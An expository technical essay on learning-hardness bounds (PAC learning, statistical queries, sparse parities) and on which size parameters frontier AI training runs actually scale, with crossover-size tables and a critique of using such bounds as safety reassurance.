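# Learning-hardness bounds and frontier scaling: which size parameter each one grows in

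## What a learning-hardness bound says

A learning-hardness bound is a result in computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computation a machine needs to learn a rule from examples. It gives a minimum amount of data or computation needed to learn some class of rules, and this minimum grows faster than any polynomial in some quantity, such as the length of the input or the number of input bits the rule depends on. Developers of frontier AI models, the largest of their day, increase other quantities from one training run to the next, mainly parameters, data and compute. Whether a bound constrains such a run depends on how the quantity it grows in relates to these.

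### The parts of a learning problem

Leslie Valiant proposed the standard formal model of learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. Kearns's *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* describes its parts. Each function in a class of target functions maps an input to 0 or 1. A data distribution generates inputs, and each example pairs an input with the target's value on it. The learner is an algorithm that receives examples and outputs a hypothesis. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The size parameter, here the input length n, is the variable in which the learner's resource use grows. A class is efficiently learnable if one learner succeeds for every target in the class and every distribution, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the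 target's description.

The definition requires a learner to succeed on every target under every distribution, so "not efficiently learnable" means only that every efficient learner fails on at least one target under at least one distribution. Many hardness theorems prove more, for instance by naming the distribution, but one has to check each theorem.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a fully specified learning problem. The targets are parity functions, whose value depends on whether an even or odd number of k chosen input bits are 1. The inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. The learner is a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. The network succeeds when its error falls to ε. About k log n examples contain enough information to identify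 the chosen bits, but a broad family of learners needs computation of order n^k. This is polynomial in n when k is fixed and exponential in k when n is fixed, so a claim that the problem is hard is incomplete unless it names the variable that grows.

### Growth rates and the crossover size

A resource requirement grows polynomially in n if some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3, bounds it from above. It grows superpolynomially if it outgrows every fixed power of n. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is the familiar case, but many rates, such as n^(log n), lie between polynomial and exponential, as Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Theorists draw the line at polynomials partly because changing the machine model or the encoding of the input almost never moves a problem across it.

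Turning a growth rate into a prediction requires a budget. We use a reference budget of 5×10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or about 2^89, for a frontier training run, and assume that it grows about fivefold a year. The crossover size of a bound is the value of the size parameter at which the bound equals the reference budget. The table gives the crossover size for three growth rates, with leading constants set to 1 and each unit of the bound counted as one operation.

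| Cost | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 | Crossover size | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^3 | 2^12 | 2^18 | 2^24 | 2^30 | about 790 million | about 1.4 billion |
| n^(log₂ n) | 2^16 | 2^36 | 2^64 | 2^100 | about 680 | about 740 |
| 2^n | 2^16 | 2^64 | 2^256 | 2^1,024 | about 89 | about 91 |

A year of growth in available compute increases the size a learner can handle by about 70 per cent if the compute it needs grows as the cube of the size, and by about two units if it grows exponentially.

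Most published bounds can't be used to make a table like this, because they hold only "for all sufficiently large n" and leave their constants open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines an inequality between growth rates as one that holds, up to some constant factor c, for every n at or above some threshold n₀. The definition doesn't limit how large c and n₀ can be. Suppose an algorithm takes n^2 steps up to n = 10^12 and 2^n steps from there on. Its running time is exponential by this definition, yet every instance that anyone will ever meet takes only n^2 steps. A purely asymptotic bound therefore implies nothing about n = 50, n = 5,000, or any other single value.

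A constant in the exponent changes a bound more than a constant factor in front does. In *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) prove that learning a small neural network with n inputs and m hidden units takes n^Ω(log m) queries to the data, where Ω means "at least some positive constant times". When n and m are both 1,024 and logarithms are base 2, a constant of 1 gives a lower bound of 2^100 queries, well above the reference budget, while a constant of 0.1 gives 2^10, about a thousand.

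Aaronson raises the same worry with an extreme example, in which an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps is much faster in practice than one that takes n^10000. Within the reference budget, the exponential algorithm can run up to n of about six billion, while the polynomial one already exceeds the budget at n = 2. He answers that such cases are rare. Polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" so often that theorists became comfortable equating the two. That is a good reason to use asymptotic results as a guide, but it is an empirical regularity about algorithms people have studied, and it gives no threshold for a new one.

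Some theorems state their constants. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent with added random noise fails to teach a parity function to a network with one hidden layer. Their theorem applies once the number of bits the function depends on reaches 72 times a logarithm that involves the network's width, the input dimension, the noise level and the number of steps. For the parity of all the input bits, with the narrowest network that their construction uses to compute it, noise of standard deviation 1 and a million training steps, this condition first holds at roughly 2,200 bits. With a single training step, it still requires nearly 1,200. Below the threshold, the theorem doesn't establish whether training succeeds or fails. Shoshani and Shamir note that in practice standard methods already fail on this function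 at moderately large dimensions, so the threshold reflects the proof technique at least as much as the difficulty of learning the function.

Experiments can show whether networks learn the parity at particular values of n and k. With n up to 30 and k up to 4, Barak and colleagues found that a wide range of ordinary networks learned it within 100,000 steps, in at least a fifth of trials at some learning rate. These results don't contradict the n^k bound; n^k is at most 810,000 at those values.

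### What stays fixed while the size parameter grows

A bound describes what happens as one quantity grows while the others are either held fixed or set as a function of it. That choice matters as much as the growth rate. As a toy example, suppose a network of size N errs on a fraction n/(n + N) of inputs of length n. If N is fixed and n grows, the error rate tends to 1. If n is fixed and N grows, it tends to 0. If both grow with N = n, it stays at one half. A report of only the fixed-N case would be accurate, but a reader would be wrong to infer from it that larger networks will fail at n = 1,000.

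In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) consider a transformer that computes a function sensitive to changes throughout its input. They perturb its parameters by a small random amount and ask how far the output moves. In their theorem, they hold the transformer fixed while the input length goes to infinity, and only then let the perturbation shrink to zero. The change in output does not vanish in this limit, though it would if the order were reversed, because at any fixed length a small enough perturbation of a continuous network barely changes its output.

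The theorem also covers families of transformers whose weights vary with input length, provided that a constant C stays bounded. C rises exponentially with the product of the model's width and the size of its attention weights. Using wider models for longer inputs therefore raises C unless the weights shrink to compensate, and the theorem may then no longer apply. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their results are asymptotic, which they list as a limitation, and leave tight bounds for finite lengths to future work.

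Other theorems hold even when the network, the number of training steps and the precision of the gradients all grow with the input size n. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent on averages over the full data cannot learn certain distributions of functions, whatever the architecture and starting weights, as long as all three quantities stay polynomial in n.

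The bound still describes what happens as n grows. In an actual training run, n is fixed, so 2^n is a fixed number, and a compute budget that grows fivefold a year will eventually exceed it. If a task required 2^120 operations, the reference budget would reach that number after about thirteen and a half years of such growth. For 2^95 operations, it would take less than three years.

### A random member of a class, or one known function

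A theorem that a class of functions is hard to learn does not imply that any particular function in the class is hard. Shoshani and Shamir observe that an "algorithm" which simply returns a given function has trivially learned it. Abbe and Sandon make the same point about networks, since a designer who knows the target can set the weights to compute it before training starts. They therefore distinguish whether training can find a given function from a random start from whether it can find an unknown function, drawn from a class, from some well-chosen start. The usual hardness bounds concern the unknown function.

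Symmetry sometimes extends the result to a known target. A network whose initial weights are independent random draws treats all its input positions alike. If it could learn the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, it could learn the parity of any other three bits just as well, because the two tasks differ only in how the inputs are labelled. So if it fails on a randomly chosen triple, it fails on every triple. This argument needs many equivalent targets. Shoshani and Shamir point out that an earlier proof of this kind, by Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adserà, does not cover the parity of all n bits, because only one subset of the bits has n members. They close that gap for their own type of network, but acknowledge that any hardness result about a single fixed function must depend on the particular algorithm and model.

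The step also requires the network to start from random weights. Once a network has trained on other data, its weights no longer treat all inputs alike, so the relabelling argument does not apply to what it learns next.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

Learning-hardness bounds usually concern functions that a network could compute with the right weights but that training fails to find. Shoshani and Shamir first show that a network with one more hidden unit than the number of relevant bits can compute the parity of those bits exactly, so 101 units suffice for 100 bits. Their main theorem shows that the trained network nevertheless ends up exponentially close to 0 on a scale where a useless network scores 0 and a perfect one scores −1. Training fails because the gradient, which determines how training moves the weights, is tiny almost everywhere, so the added noise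 outweighs it and the weights move at random.

Transformers show the same gap. Hahn and Rofin recount how David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed by hand a transformer that computes parity, then confirmed in experiments that gradient training could not find such a solution in practice. A number of examples proportional to the input length is enough to determine the parity, and Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, can quickly find it from them. The learner here lacks neither the ability to represent the target, which more parameters could provide, nor the information to identify it, which more data could provide.

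Hardness therefore depends on both the problem and the learner. Abbe and Sandon construct special networks on which SGD can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination. Nobody trains such networks for practical use, but because they exist, a hardness theorem about "deep learning" as a whole must restrict the network, the starting weights or the training procedure.

### Statistical queries

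Most of the bounds that apply to gradient training come from the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced. In this model, the learner submits queries instead of receiving individual examples. Each query consists of a function q of one labelled example and a tolerance τ, and an oracle returns the average of q over the data distribution to within ±τ. Efficient learners may submit only polynomially many queries, and their tolerances may shrink only polynomially. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) explains that anyone with real data can simulate the oracle, answering k queries with failure probability δ by averaging over about log(k/δ)/τ² examples for each query.

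A gradient averaged over data fits this description, as Goel and colleagues set out for the squared error:

1. Let h(x) be the network's output on input x, and y the correct label. The loss on one example is (h(x) − y)².
2. Its derivative with respect to one parameter θ is 2(h(x) − y) · ∂h(x)/∂θ. With the current weights fixed, this is a function of the single example (x, y).
3. The gradient over the whole distribution is the average of that function. After rescaling to a standard range, this is exactly what a statistical query requests.
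4. Finite samples and rounding make the computed average slightly wrong, and the tolerance τ allows for this.

A run of T steps on P parameters thus amounts to about P × T queries, so a lower bound on the number of queries is also a lower bound on P × T.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose a class contains d pairwise uncorrelated functions with values ±1. For any query function with values between −1 and 1, the squared correlations with all d candidates sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² candidates can correlate with it more strongly than τ. An oracle answer of zero rules out only those candidates, so the learner needs on the order of dτ² queries. The exact theorem in Reyzin's survey gives (dτ² − 1)/2 and allows small correlations between the candidates. For parity functions on n bits, d is 2^n, and for decision trees with n nodes, it is at least n^(c log n) for some constant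 c.

With n = 100, the formula gives about 6×10^23 queries to learn a parity at a tolerance of 10^−3, and about 6×10^9 at a tolerance of 10^−10. The number of queries needed therefore depends on their precision, and the input length alone does not determine either. SGD examines training points individually, so, as Goel and colleagues note, it is formally outside the SQ model.

### The safety argument and three questions

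These bounds matter to AI safety because they suggest a reason for reassurance, which runs in three lines:

1. A certain dangerous behaviour requires a model to compute a function from some class.
2. That class is provably hard for gradient-based training.
3. So training will not produce the behaviour.

The word "hard" in line 2 hides a size parameter, and the conclusion holds only for large enough values of it. The argument also moves from a class to one behaviour, which needs a step like the symmetry argument above. Three questions expose the hidden parameter in any particular case:

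1. **Which variable does the bound grow in?** The theorem's own statement settles this, provided that one keeps apart quantities such as n, k and m.
2. **What value does that variable take in the training run?** Where the constants are known, one can compare the value with the crossover size. Where they are not, experiments at nearby sizes are the better evidence.
3. **Does scaling up move it?** If more parameters, data and compute leave the variable where it is, the cost of learning stays put while the budget rises. If scaling raises the variable too, the outcome depends on which grows faster, the cost or the budget.

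## What grows when a frontier training run is scaled up

Compute, total parameters, data and context length are rising from one frontier training run to the next, while the number of bits per stored value is falling. In at least one leading model family, width and depth stayed the same from one generation to the next.

### Training compute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2×10^25 operations. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5×10^26 operations. The reference budget comes from this estimate. By these estimates, training compute grew about fourfold a year between the two models. Across frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The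 November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) keeps the fivefold figure and attributes the growth to more chips working in parallel, longer runs and more powerful chips.

No compute estimate appears to be public for the closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but doesn't give their training compute. If the fivefold trend has continued since Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5×10^27 operations, ten times the reference budget. This is only an extrapolation, and newer models aren't always larger. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and was smaller, yet *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, notes that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better. Epoch AI reports that compute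 spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but these totals don't show the size of a training run because they also include experiments and serving customers.

Fivefold growth may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. To keep growing fivefold, the largest run must double either its share of new chips or its length each year. Developers have some room to increase the share, because final training runs use a small part of their research compute. Epoch AI puts that part at about 12 per cent for the Chinese developer MiniMax in 2025, excluding its Hailuo models, and finds a similar ratio at OpenAI. A share of 12 per cent can double three times before it reaches 100 per cent. Longer runs have contributed about a third of scaling since 2018, but they are a less certain source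 of growth. Epoch AI warns that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

### Parameters, width and depth

Developers rarely publish the architecture of closed models, so the most detailed recent figures come from models with public weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes two of them, V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek-AI estimates that V4-Pro trails the leading closed models in reasoning by three to six months.

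However, its training run was far smaller than the reference budget. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token (a word or word fragment), two to compute the output and four to compute the gradient. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, this gives about 10^25 operations, a fiftieth of the reference budget, not counting attention over long sequences and later training stages.

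| Quantity | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Change from run to run |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | Rises (V3.2 had 671 billion) |
| Parameters active per token | 49 billion | Rises slowly (V3.2 had 37 billion) |
| Width | 7,168 | Same as in V3 |
| Depth | 61 layers | Same as in V3 |
| Training tokens | 33 trillion | Rises |
| Largest batch | 94.4 million tokens | Rises with model size |
| Longest training sequence | 1 million tokens | Rises |
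| Number format | 4-bit for expert weights, 8-bit for most others | Fewer bits |

Width here means how many numbers the network uses to represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. Total parameters could more than double without any change in width because V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek V4* (2026), a separate technical summary of the model, attributes all of the parameter growth to these experts. V4-Pro has 384 experts per layer where V3 had 256, and each is 1.5 times as wide inside, which multiplies the experts' parameters by 2.25. Each token uses only six of the 384, plus one expert that all tokens share, so the computation per token grew much less than the parameter count did.

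Width and depth do grow over longer ranges of scale. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses models from 20 million to 750 million parameters, with width rising from 256 to 1,536 and depth from 4 layers to 24. V4-Pro has about 2,100 times as many parameters as the largest of those models, but less than five times the width and two and a half times the depth. Theorems such as Hahn and Rofin's contain a constant that depends on width, and a developer can add a trillion parameters without changing width's contribution to that constant.

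### Data, batch size and context length

DeepSeek-AI built the training data for V4 by expanding its V3 data, with more long documents and more text in languages other than English and Chinese. The V4 data exceeds 32 trillion tokens. The supply of new text is limited, so part of the growth in training tokens may have to come from repeating text.

A batch is the set of tokens over which the training program averages the gradient before each weight update. DeepSeek-AI started each run with small batches and increased them to 75.5 million tokens for V4-Flash and 94.4 million for V4-Pro. The much smaller models in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* used about one million. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel. They also make the averages more accurate, which affects what functions training can find, and reduce the number of updates for a given amount of data. If V4-Pro had used its largest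 batch size throughout, its 33 trillion training tokens would have provided about 350,000 updates.

Context length, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, rises both between model generations and within a run. V4-Pro began training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and moved through 16,000 and 64,000 to one million. In a standard transformer, each token attends to every earlier one, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* reports that training a model of 259 million parameters on 10 billion tokens took 27.9 GPU hours with sequences of 512 tokens and 83.4 with sequences of 32,000.

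DeepSeek-AI reduced this computation by compressing groups of tokens into single entries and, in some layers, letting each token attend to only a selection of them. At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro generates a token with 27 per cent of the operations V3.2 needs. Sequence length is the size parameter in some hardness bounds, so scaling can raise it directly. But a longer maximum doesn't lengthen any particular task, such as a question that takes 200 tokens to state.

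### Number formats

A computer can store a number more precisely when it uses more bits. A 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion possible values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Using fewer bits saves memory and, on suitable chips, speeds up arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* credits lower-precision formats with reducing the power required for a given amount of training compute eightfold over ten years.

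V4-Pro stores its routed experts, which hold nearly all of its 1.6 trillion parameters, as 4-bit numbers, and most of its other weights as 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek-AI introduced the 4-bit format after pretraining, by training the model further with the rounding in place so that it could adapt. On current chips, multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers is no faster at peak than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek-AI expects that future chips could make the mixed multiplication a third more efficient.

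Researchers are also trying to use low precision throughout pretraining. *Delta-Matching* (2026) aims to close the remaining gap in 8-bit training, and it cites a 2026 NVIDIA paper on pretraining language models in a 4-bit format. These bit widths apply to the numbers that enter the main multiplications. Training programs often add up the results and keep the gradients in wider formats, so an 8-bit run does not necessarily have the 8-bit gradient precision that matters for some bounds.

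### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers of closed models generally don't disclose what share of compute goes to reinforcement learning, so there is no firm public measure of how that share is changing.

DeepSeek-AI reports that it first trained separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour. The difference between pretraining and reinforcement learning matters for hardness bounds because pretraining gives the learner a correct answer for every token, while reinforcement learning may give it one score for an output thousands of tokens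 long. The same number of operations can therefore supply very different amounts of feedback.

### What the fitted scaling laws predict

Developers use scaling laws to help decide how to divide compute between parameters and data. These laws are formulas that researchers fit to many small runs and extrapolate to larger ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives the best-known one as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and A, B, α and β are constants that come from the fit. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If α and β are equal, the lowest loss for a given budget comes from increasing N and D by the same factor, so fivefold compute means about 2.2 times as many parameters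 and tokens. If both exponents are 0.3, the last two terms each shrink by about a fifth. The formula has no variable for the size of the target function, whether measured by the number of relevant bits or by the length of the sequence the function depends on.

The loss is an average over all the text, so it can keep falling along this curve while the model still guesses on one rare function. A smooth scaling curve is therefore compatible with a hardness bound for that function. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity, another measure of average prediction error, had improved over time, and proposed using it to pace AI development. These figures can track overall progress without revealing compute, but like the loss, they can't show which functions a model has learned.

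Bryant and Liu also point out that the fitted constants hold only for one family of architectures, one data distribution and one training recipe. The standard formula is inaccurate when developers reuse data, because it does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, so they propose a formula that does. In 16 of 18 tests on runs with more compute or more data than those used for fitting, its median error was lower than that of every rival formula. Under their formula, if the supply of unique data is fixed, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond a certain model size, even with unlimited compute. Past that size, adding parameters does not improve even average loss unless the developer also finds more data.

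### Crossover sizes at other budgets

The next table gives the crossover sizes for smaller and larger budgets. It again treats each bound as a number of operations and sets the leading constants to 1.

| Budget in operations | n^3 | n^(log₂ n) | 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7×10^24 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 210 million | 550 | 83 |
| 2×10^25 (GPT-4) | 270 million | 580 | 84 |
| 5×10^26 (reference budget) | 790 million | 680 | 89 |
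| 2.5×10^27 (fivefold increase) | 1.4 billion | 740 | 91 |
| 5×10^29 (thousandfold increase) | 7.9 billion | 980 | 99 |

A fivefold increase adds only about two to the crossover size for 2^n, and a thousandfold increase, which takes a little over four years at the current rate, adds ten. The missing estimates for 2026 therefore have a limited effect. If the largest closed run used ten times the reference budget, the crossover size for 2^n would be 92 instead of 89.

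Counting each unit in a bound as one operation favors the learner, especially when the bound counts statistical queries. To the extent that gradient steps behave like such queries, each weight update makes one query per parameter. For V4-Pro, 350,000 updates of 1.6 trillion parameters come to about 5.6×10^17 queries, or 2^59, although the run took about 2^83 operations. Each query takes about 17 million operations because it averages over a whole batch. At that rate, the reference budget allows about 3×10^19 queries, and the crossover size falls from 89 to about 65 for 2^n and from 680 to about 260 for n^(log₂ n).

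Better algorithms raise the effective budget, which is the compute an older method would need to reach the same result. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters against V3.2's 37 billion, yet its base model scores higher on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek-AI reports. DeepSeek-AI credits improvements in architecture, data and training methods. But V4-Flash scores lower than V3.2 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and on the programming test BigCodeBench, so an average gain in efficiency needn't carry over to a particular skill.

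Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. This range probably overstates the yearly gain in effective training compute, because it measures the cost of running models rather than training them, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips. Even so, if the whole range applied to the reference budget, a year's progress would add only between 3 and 10 to the crossover size for 2^n, and would multiply the crossover size for n^3 by between 2 and 10.

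Applying such gains to a lower bound raises another problem. If the bound holds for every learner of a certain type, a better learner of that type can use less computation per query, but it still needs at least as many queries as the bound requires. A learner of another type may avoid the bound altogether. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, where the task is to recover a hidden pattern from noisy four-way arrays of numbers with p entries along each side. When the arrays are symmetric, statistical query algorithms that make polynomially many queries need at least about p^3 samples, while spectral methods, which use the eigenvalues or singular values of a matrix, need only about p^2. If p is 1,000 and the constants are 1, the first need at least a billion samples and the second a million. Maleki and colleagues list as an open question how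 more data or slightly more computation changes what is achievable in problems of this kind.

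## Number of relevant bits: parity functions

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) compares the parity of k bits among n to a light bulb in a room with n switches. Only k of the switches control the bulb, and flipping any one of those k turns it on or off. The learner sees random settings of all n switches and the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which k control it. Both n and k are size parameters, but they affect the difficulty of learning very differently.

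### Why a nearly correct guess earns no signal

The argument is easiest with each bit written as +1 or −1, where −1 stands for 1 and +1 for 0. The parity of a set S of bits is then their product, which is −1 exactly when S contains an odd number of −1s. Suppose the target is the parity of S and the learner guesses a different set, S′. The correlation between target and guess is the average of their product over all inputs:

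1. Multiply the two parities. A bit in both sets appears twice, and its square is 1, so it drops out. This leaves the product of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets.
2. Because the sets differ, there is at least one such bit. Call it b.
3. Pair each input with the input that differs from it only in b. The remaining product is +1 on one member of the pair and −1 on the other. When inputs are uniformly random, both members are equally likely.
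4. Every pair therefore averages to zero, and so does the whole.

Two uncorrelated functions with values ±1 agree on exactly half of all inputs. If the target depends on bits 1 to 10 and the learner guesses bits 1 to 9 and bit 11, the guess is right half the time, and so is a guess with no correct bits. In many search problems, a learner can make small changes and keep the ones that raise accuracy. Here, the accuracy of a guessed parity stays at 50 per cent until every bit is right, then jumps to 100.

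### Queries, examples and operations

The number of ways to choose k bits out of n is C(n, k) = n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1)/k!, which grows as n^k when k is fixed. Since the parities on these subsets are all uncorrelated, the counting argument for statistical queries applies to all of them, and a learner with tolerance τ needs on the order of C(n, k) × τ² queries, or n^k when τ is constant. Barak and colleagues conclude that statistical query algorithms can't do much better than trying every subset.

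For specific values of n and k, the number of k-element subsets, C(n, k), is a better guide than n^k. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, n^k is 10^30, while C(n, k) is about 2.6×10^23, almost four million times smaller.

The learner needs far fewer examples than queries, but finding the one subset that fits the examples is difficult. A wrong subset predicts the label of a random example correctly half the time, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After m examples, the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit the data is about C(n, k)/2^m. Identifying the target therefore takes about log₂ C(n, k) examples, which is of order k log n. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, this is 78 examples. After 100 examples, the expected number of wrong subsets left is about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

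Gaussian elimination can find the relevant bits quickly if the labels contain no errors. With bits written as 0 and 1 again, each input position gets an unknown that is 1 if the position is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives a linear equation in which the label equals the sum, modulo 2, of the input bits times their unknowns. Slightly more than n random examples determine all n unknowns, and solving the equations takes about n³ operations whatever k is. For n = 1,000, that is a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

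Elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and one wrong equation corrupts every sum that includes it. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a set of 1,000 equations has about one chance in 23,000 of containing no errors. Theorists believe that every algorithm needs n^Ω(k) steps to learn sparse parities from noisy labels, and Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief. Proofs exist only for restricted learners, such as statistical query algorithms and streaming algorithms, which read examples one at a time with limited memory.

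Edelman and colleagues write the conjectured minimum computation as n^(ck), where c is an unknown positive constant. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, this minimum is 10^30 if c is 1 and 10^15 if c is one half.

### How gradient descent finds a parity

Networks can learn small parities because the gradient depends on the target's correlation with functions that aren't parities. Barak and colleagues explain this with a single neuron that starts with equal weights on all inputs. The neuron is active when the sum of the bits is positive, so it computes a majority vote. The gradient for the weight on bit i is, up to sign, the average of the target times bit i times this vote.

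Multiplying the target by bit i gives a parity of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because the bit cancels, and a parity of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. A majority vote correlates slightly more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the weights on relevant bits receive slightly larger gradients. The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. For k = 4 and constants of 1, the difference is about 0.006 at n = 30 and takes 27,000 examples to detect. At n = 1,000, it is about 0.00003 and takes a billion examples.

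In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary training exploits this signal. They used fifteen network configurations: six networks with one hidden layer, eight single neurons with unusual activation functions, and one network that multiplies several linear functions together. They trained each on parities with n of 10, 20 and 30 and k of 2, 3 and 4, and varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the distribution of starting weights and the loss function. For every combination, at least a fifth of trials at some learning rate reached 100 per cent accuracy on 8,192 test examples within 100,000 steps. Small transformers also succeeded, but they needed batches of at least 16 examples and Adam, a more elaborate version of SGD.

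In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start in a million trials, whereas a random search for the right subset would sometimes succeed early. They also found that the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily while accuracy was flat, so a model that still performs at chance may be most of the way to learning the function.

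The largest of these problems has only 27,405 candidate subsets, and larger ones proved harder than the small cases suggested. In further runs, with n from 10 to 40 and k up to 8, the number of steps grew as a fixed power of n for small n, but the exponent rose as n increased. Barak and colleagues suspect the exponent rises because the weights drift while the network is still accumulating the signal, which changes the signal. Extrapolating from small n would then underestimate the number of steps needed at large n.

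Later tests have used larger n at small k. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) compares training methods on parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. These have 79,800, 161,700 and 230,300 candidate subsets. The number of subsets stays roughly similar as n falls eightfold because k rises from 2 to 4.

### Trading data, width, steps and luck

A training run can spend its resources on a parity in several ways. Edelman and colleagues prove a lower bound that connects four of them: the number of parameters r, the number of steps T, the error τ in each gradient value and the probability of success δ. If

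rT/(τ²δ) ≤ ½ C(n, k),

then there is a parity of k bits for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the training path carries no information about the target. Averaging over about 1/τ² examples gives a gradient with error τ, so 1/τ² stands for the number of examples per step. To escape the bound, the product of parameters, steps, examples per step and 1/δ has to exceed half the number of subsets. A learner that accepts a low probability of success needs less of everything else, and can make up for it by starting again many times.

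To compare this bound with the reference budget, suppose that a network with all its parameters active trains on only one parity problem and uses each example once, with each token counting as an example. Steps times examples per step is then the total number of training examples. At six operations per parameter per token, the reference budget allows a product of parameters and examples of about 8×10^25. For n = 1,000, half the number of subsets of size k is 1.2×10^25 at k = 11 and 9.8×10^26 at k = 12. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem therefore implies that the run fails at least nine times in ten on some parity of 12 bits. It does not determine whether the run succeeds on parities of 11 bits.

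Edelman and colleagues also show how a wider network can learn from fewer examples. Each hidden neuron starts with connections to only s of the n inputs. If those s inputs include all k relevant bits, the neuron can identify them with about s^(k−1) examples instead of n^(k−1). The chance of this is about (s/n)^k, so the network needs on the order of (n/s)^k neurons for at least one to be likely to have all k bits among its inputs. Halving s multiplies the required width by 2^k and divides the number of examples by 2^(k−1). For k = 10, this means 1,024 times as many neurons and 1/512 as many examples. The analysis requires s to be well above k, with related results for s below k.

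The experiments covered about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and data sets from 100 to a million examples. Wide networks learned from far fewer than n^k examples. Extra width also raised the success rate and reduced the number of steps. More data sometimes made success rarer or slower, but this effect disappeared in wider networks.

Barak and colleagues had found less benefit from width. They trained networks with up to three million neurons on parities of 3 bits, and beyond a certain width training got no faster. Width helps most when data is scarce, which may explain the difference, since their networks received fresh examples at every step while those of Edelman and colleagues reused a fixed data set.

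Neurons that all compute nearly the same thing add little, so *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) replaces the number of neurons with an effective width, the number of independent functions needed to approximate all the neurons' outputs. For networks with one hidden layer and nonnegative starting weights, the paper derives that effective width times the number of examples must be of order n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors.

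The derivation assumes that evidence from successive examples adds up as if the weights did not change, a simplification that may fail at larger n. Singh and colleagues tested the prediction for k = 3 with n between 5 and 11. Their results fit the predicted n² growth, but tests on such small inputs are weak evidence about n in the thousands.

### Parities of half the bits

When k is half of n, rather than small and fixed as it has been so far, the number of subsets grows almost as fast as 2^n. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports more than 50,000 training runs, mostly on such parities. In 10,000 steps, one of the models, a three-layer feed-forward network, reliably learned parities with n up to 16 from 8,000 examples, and up to 22 from 80,000. Ten times the data therefore raised the largest k it reliably learned from 8 to 11, while the number of subsets rose from 12,870 to 705,432.

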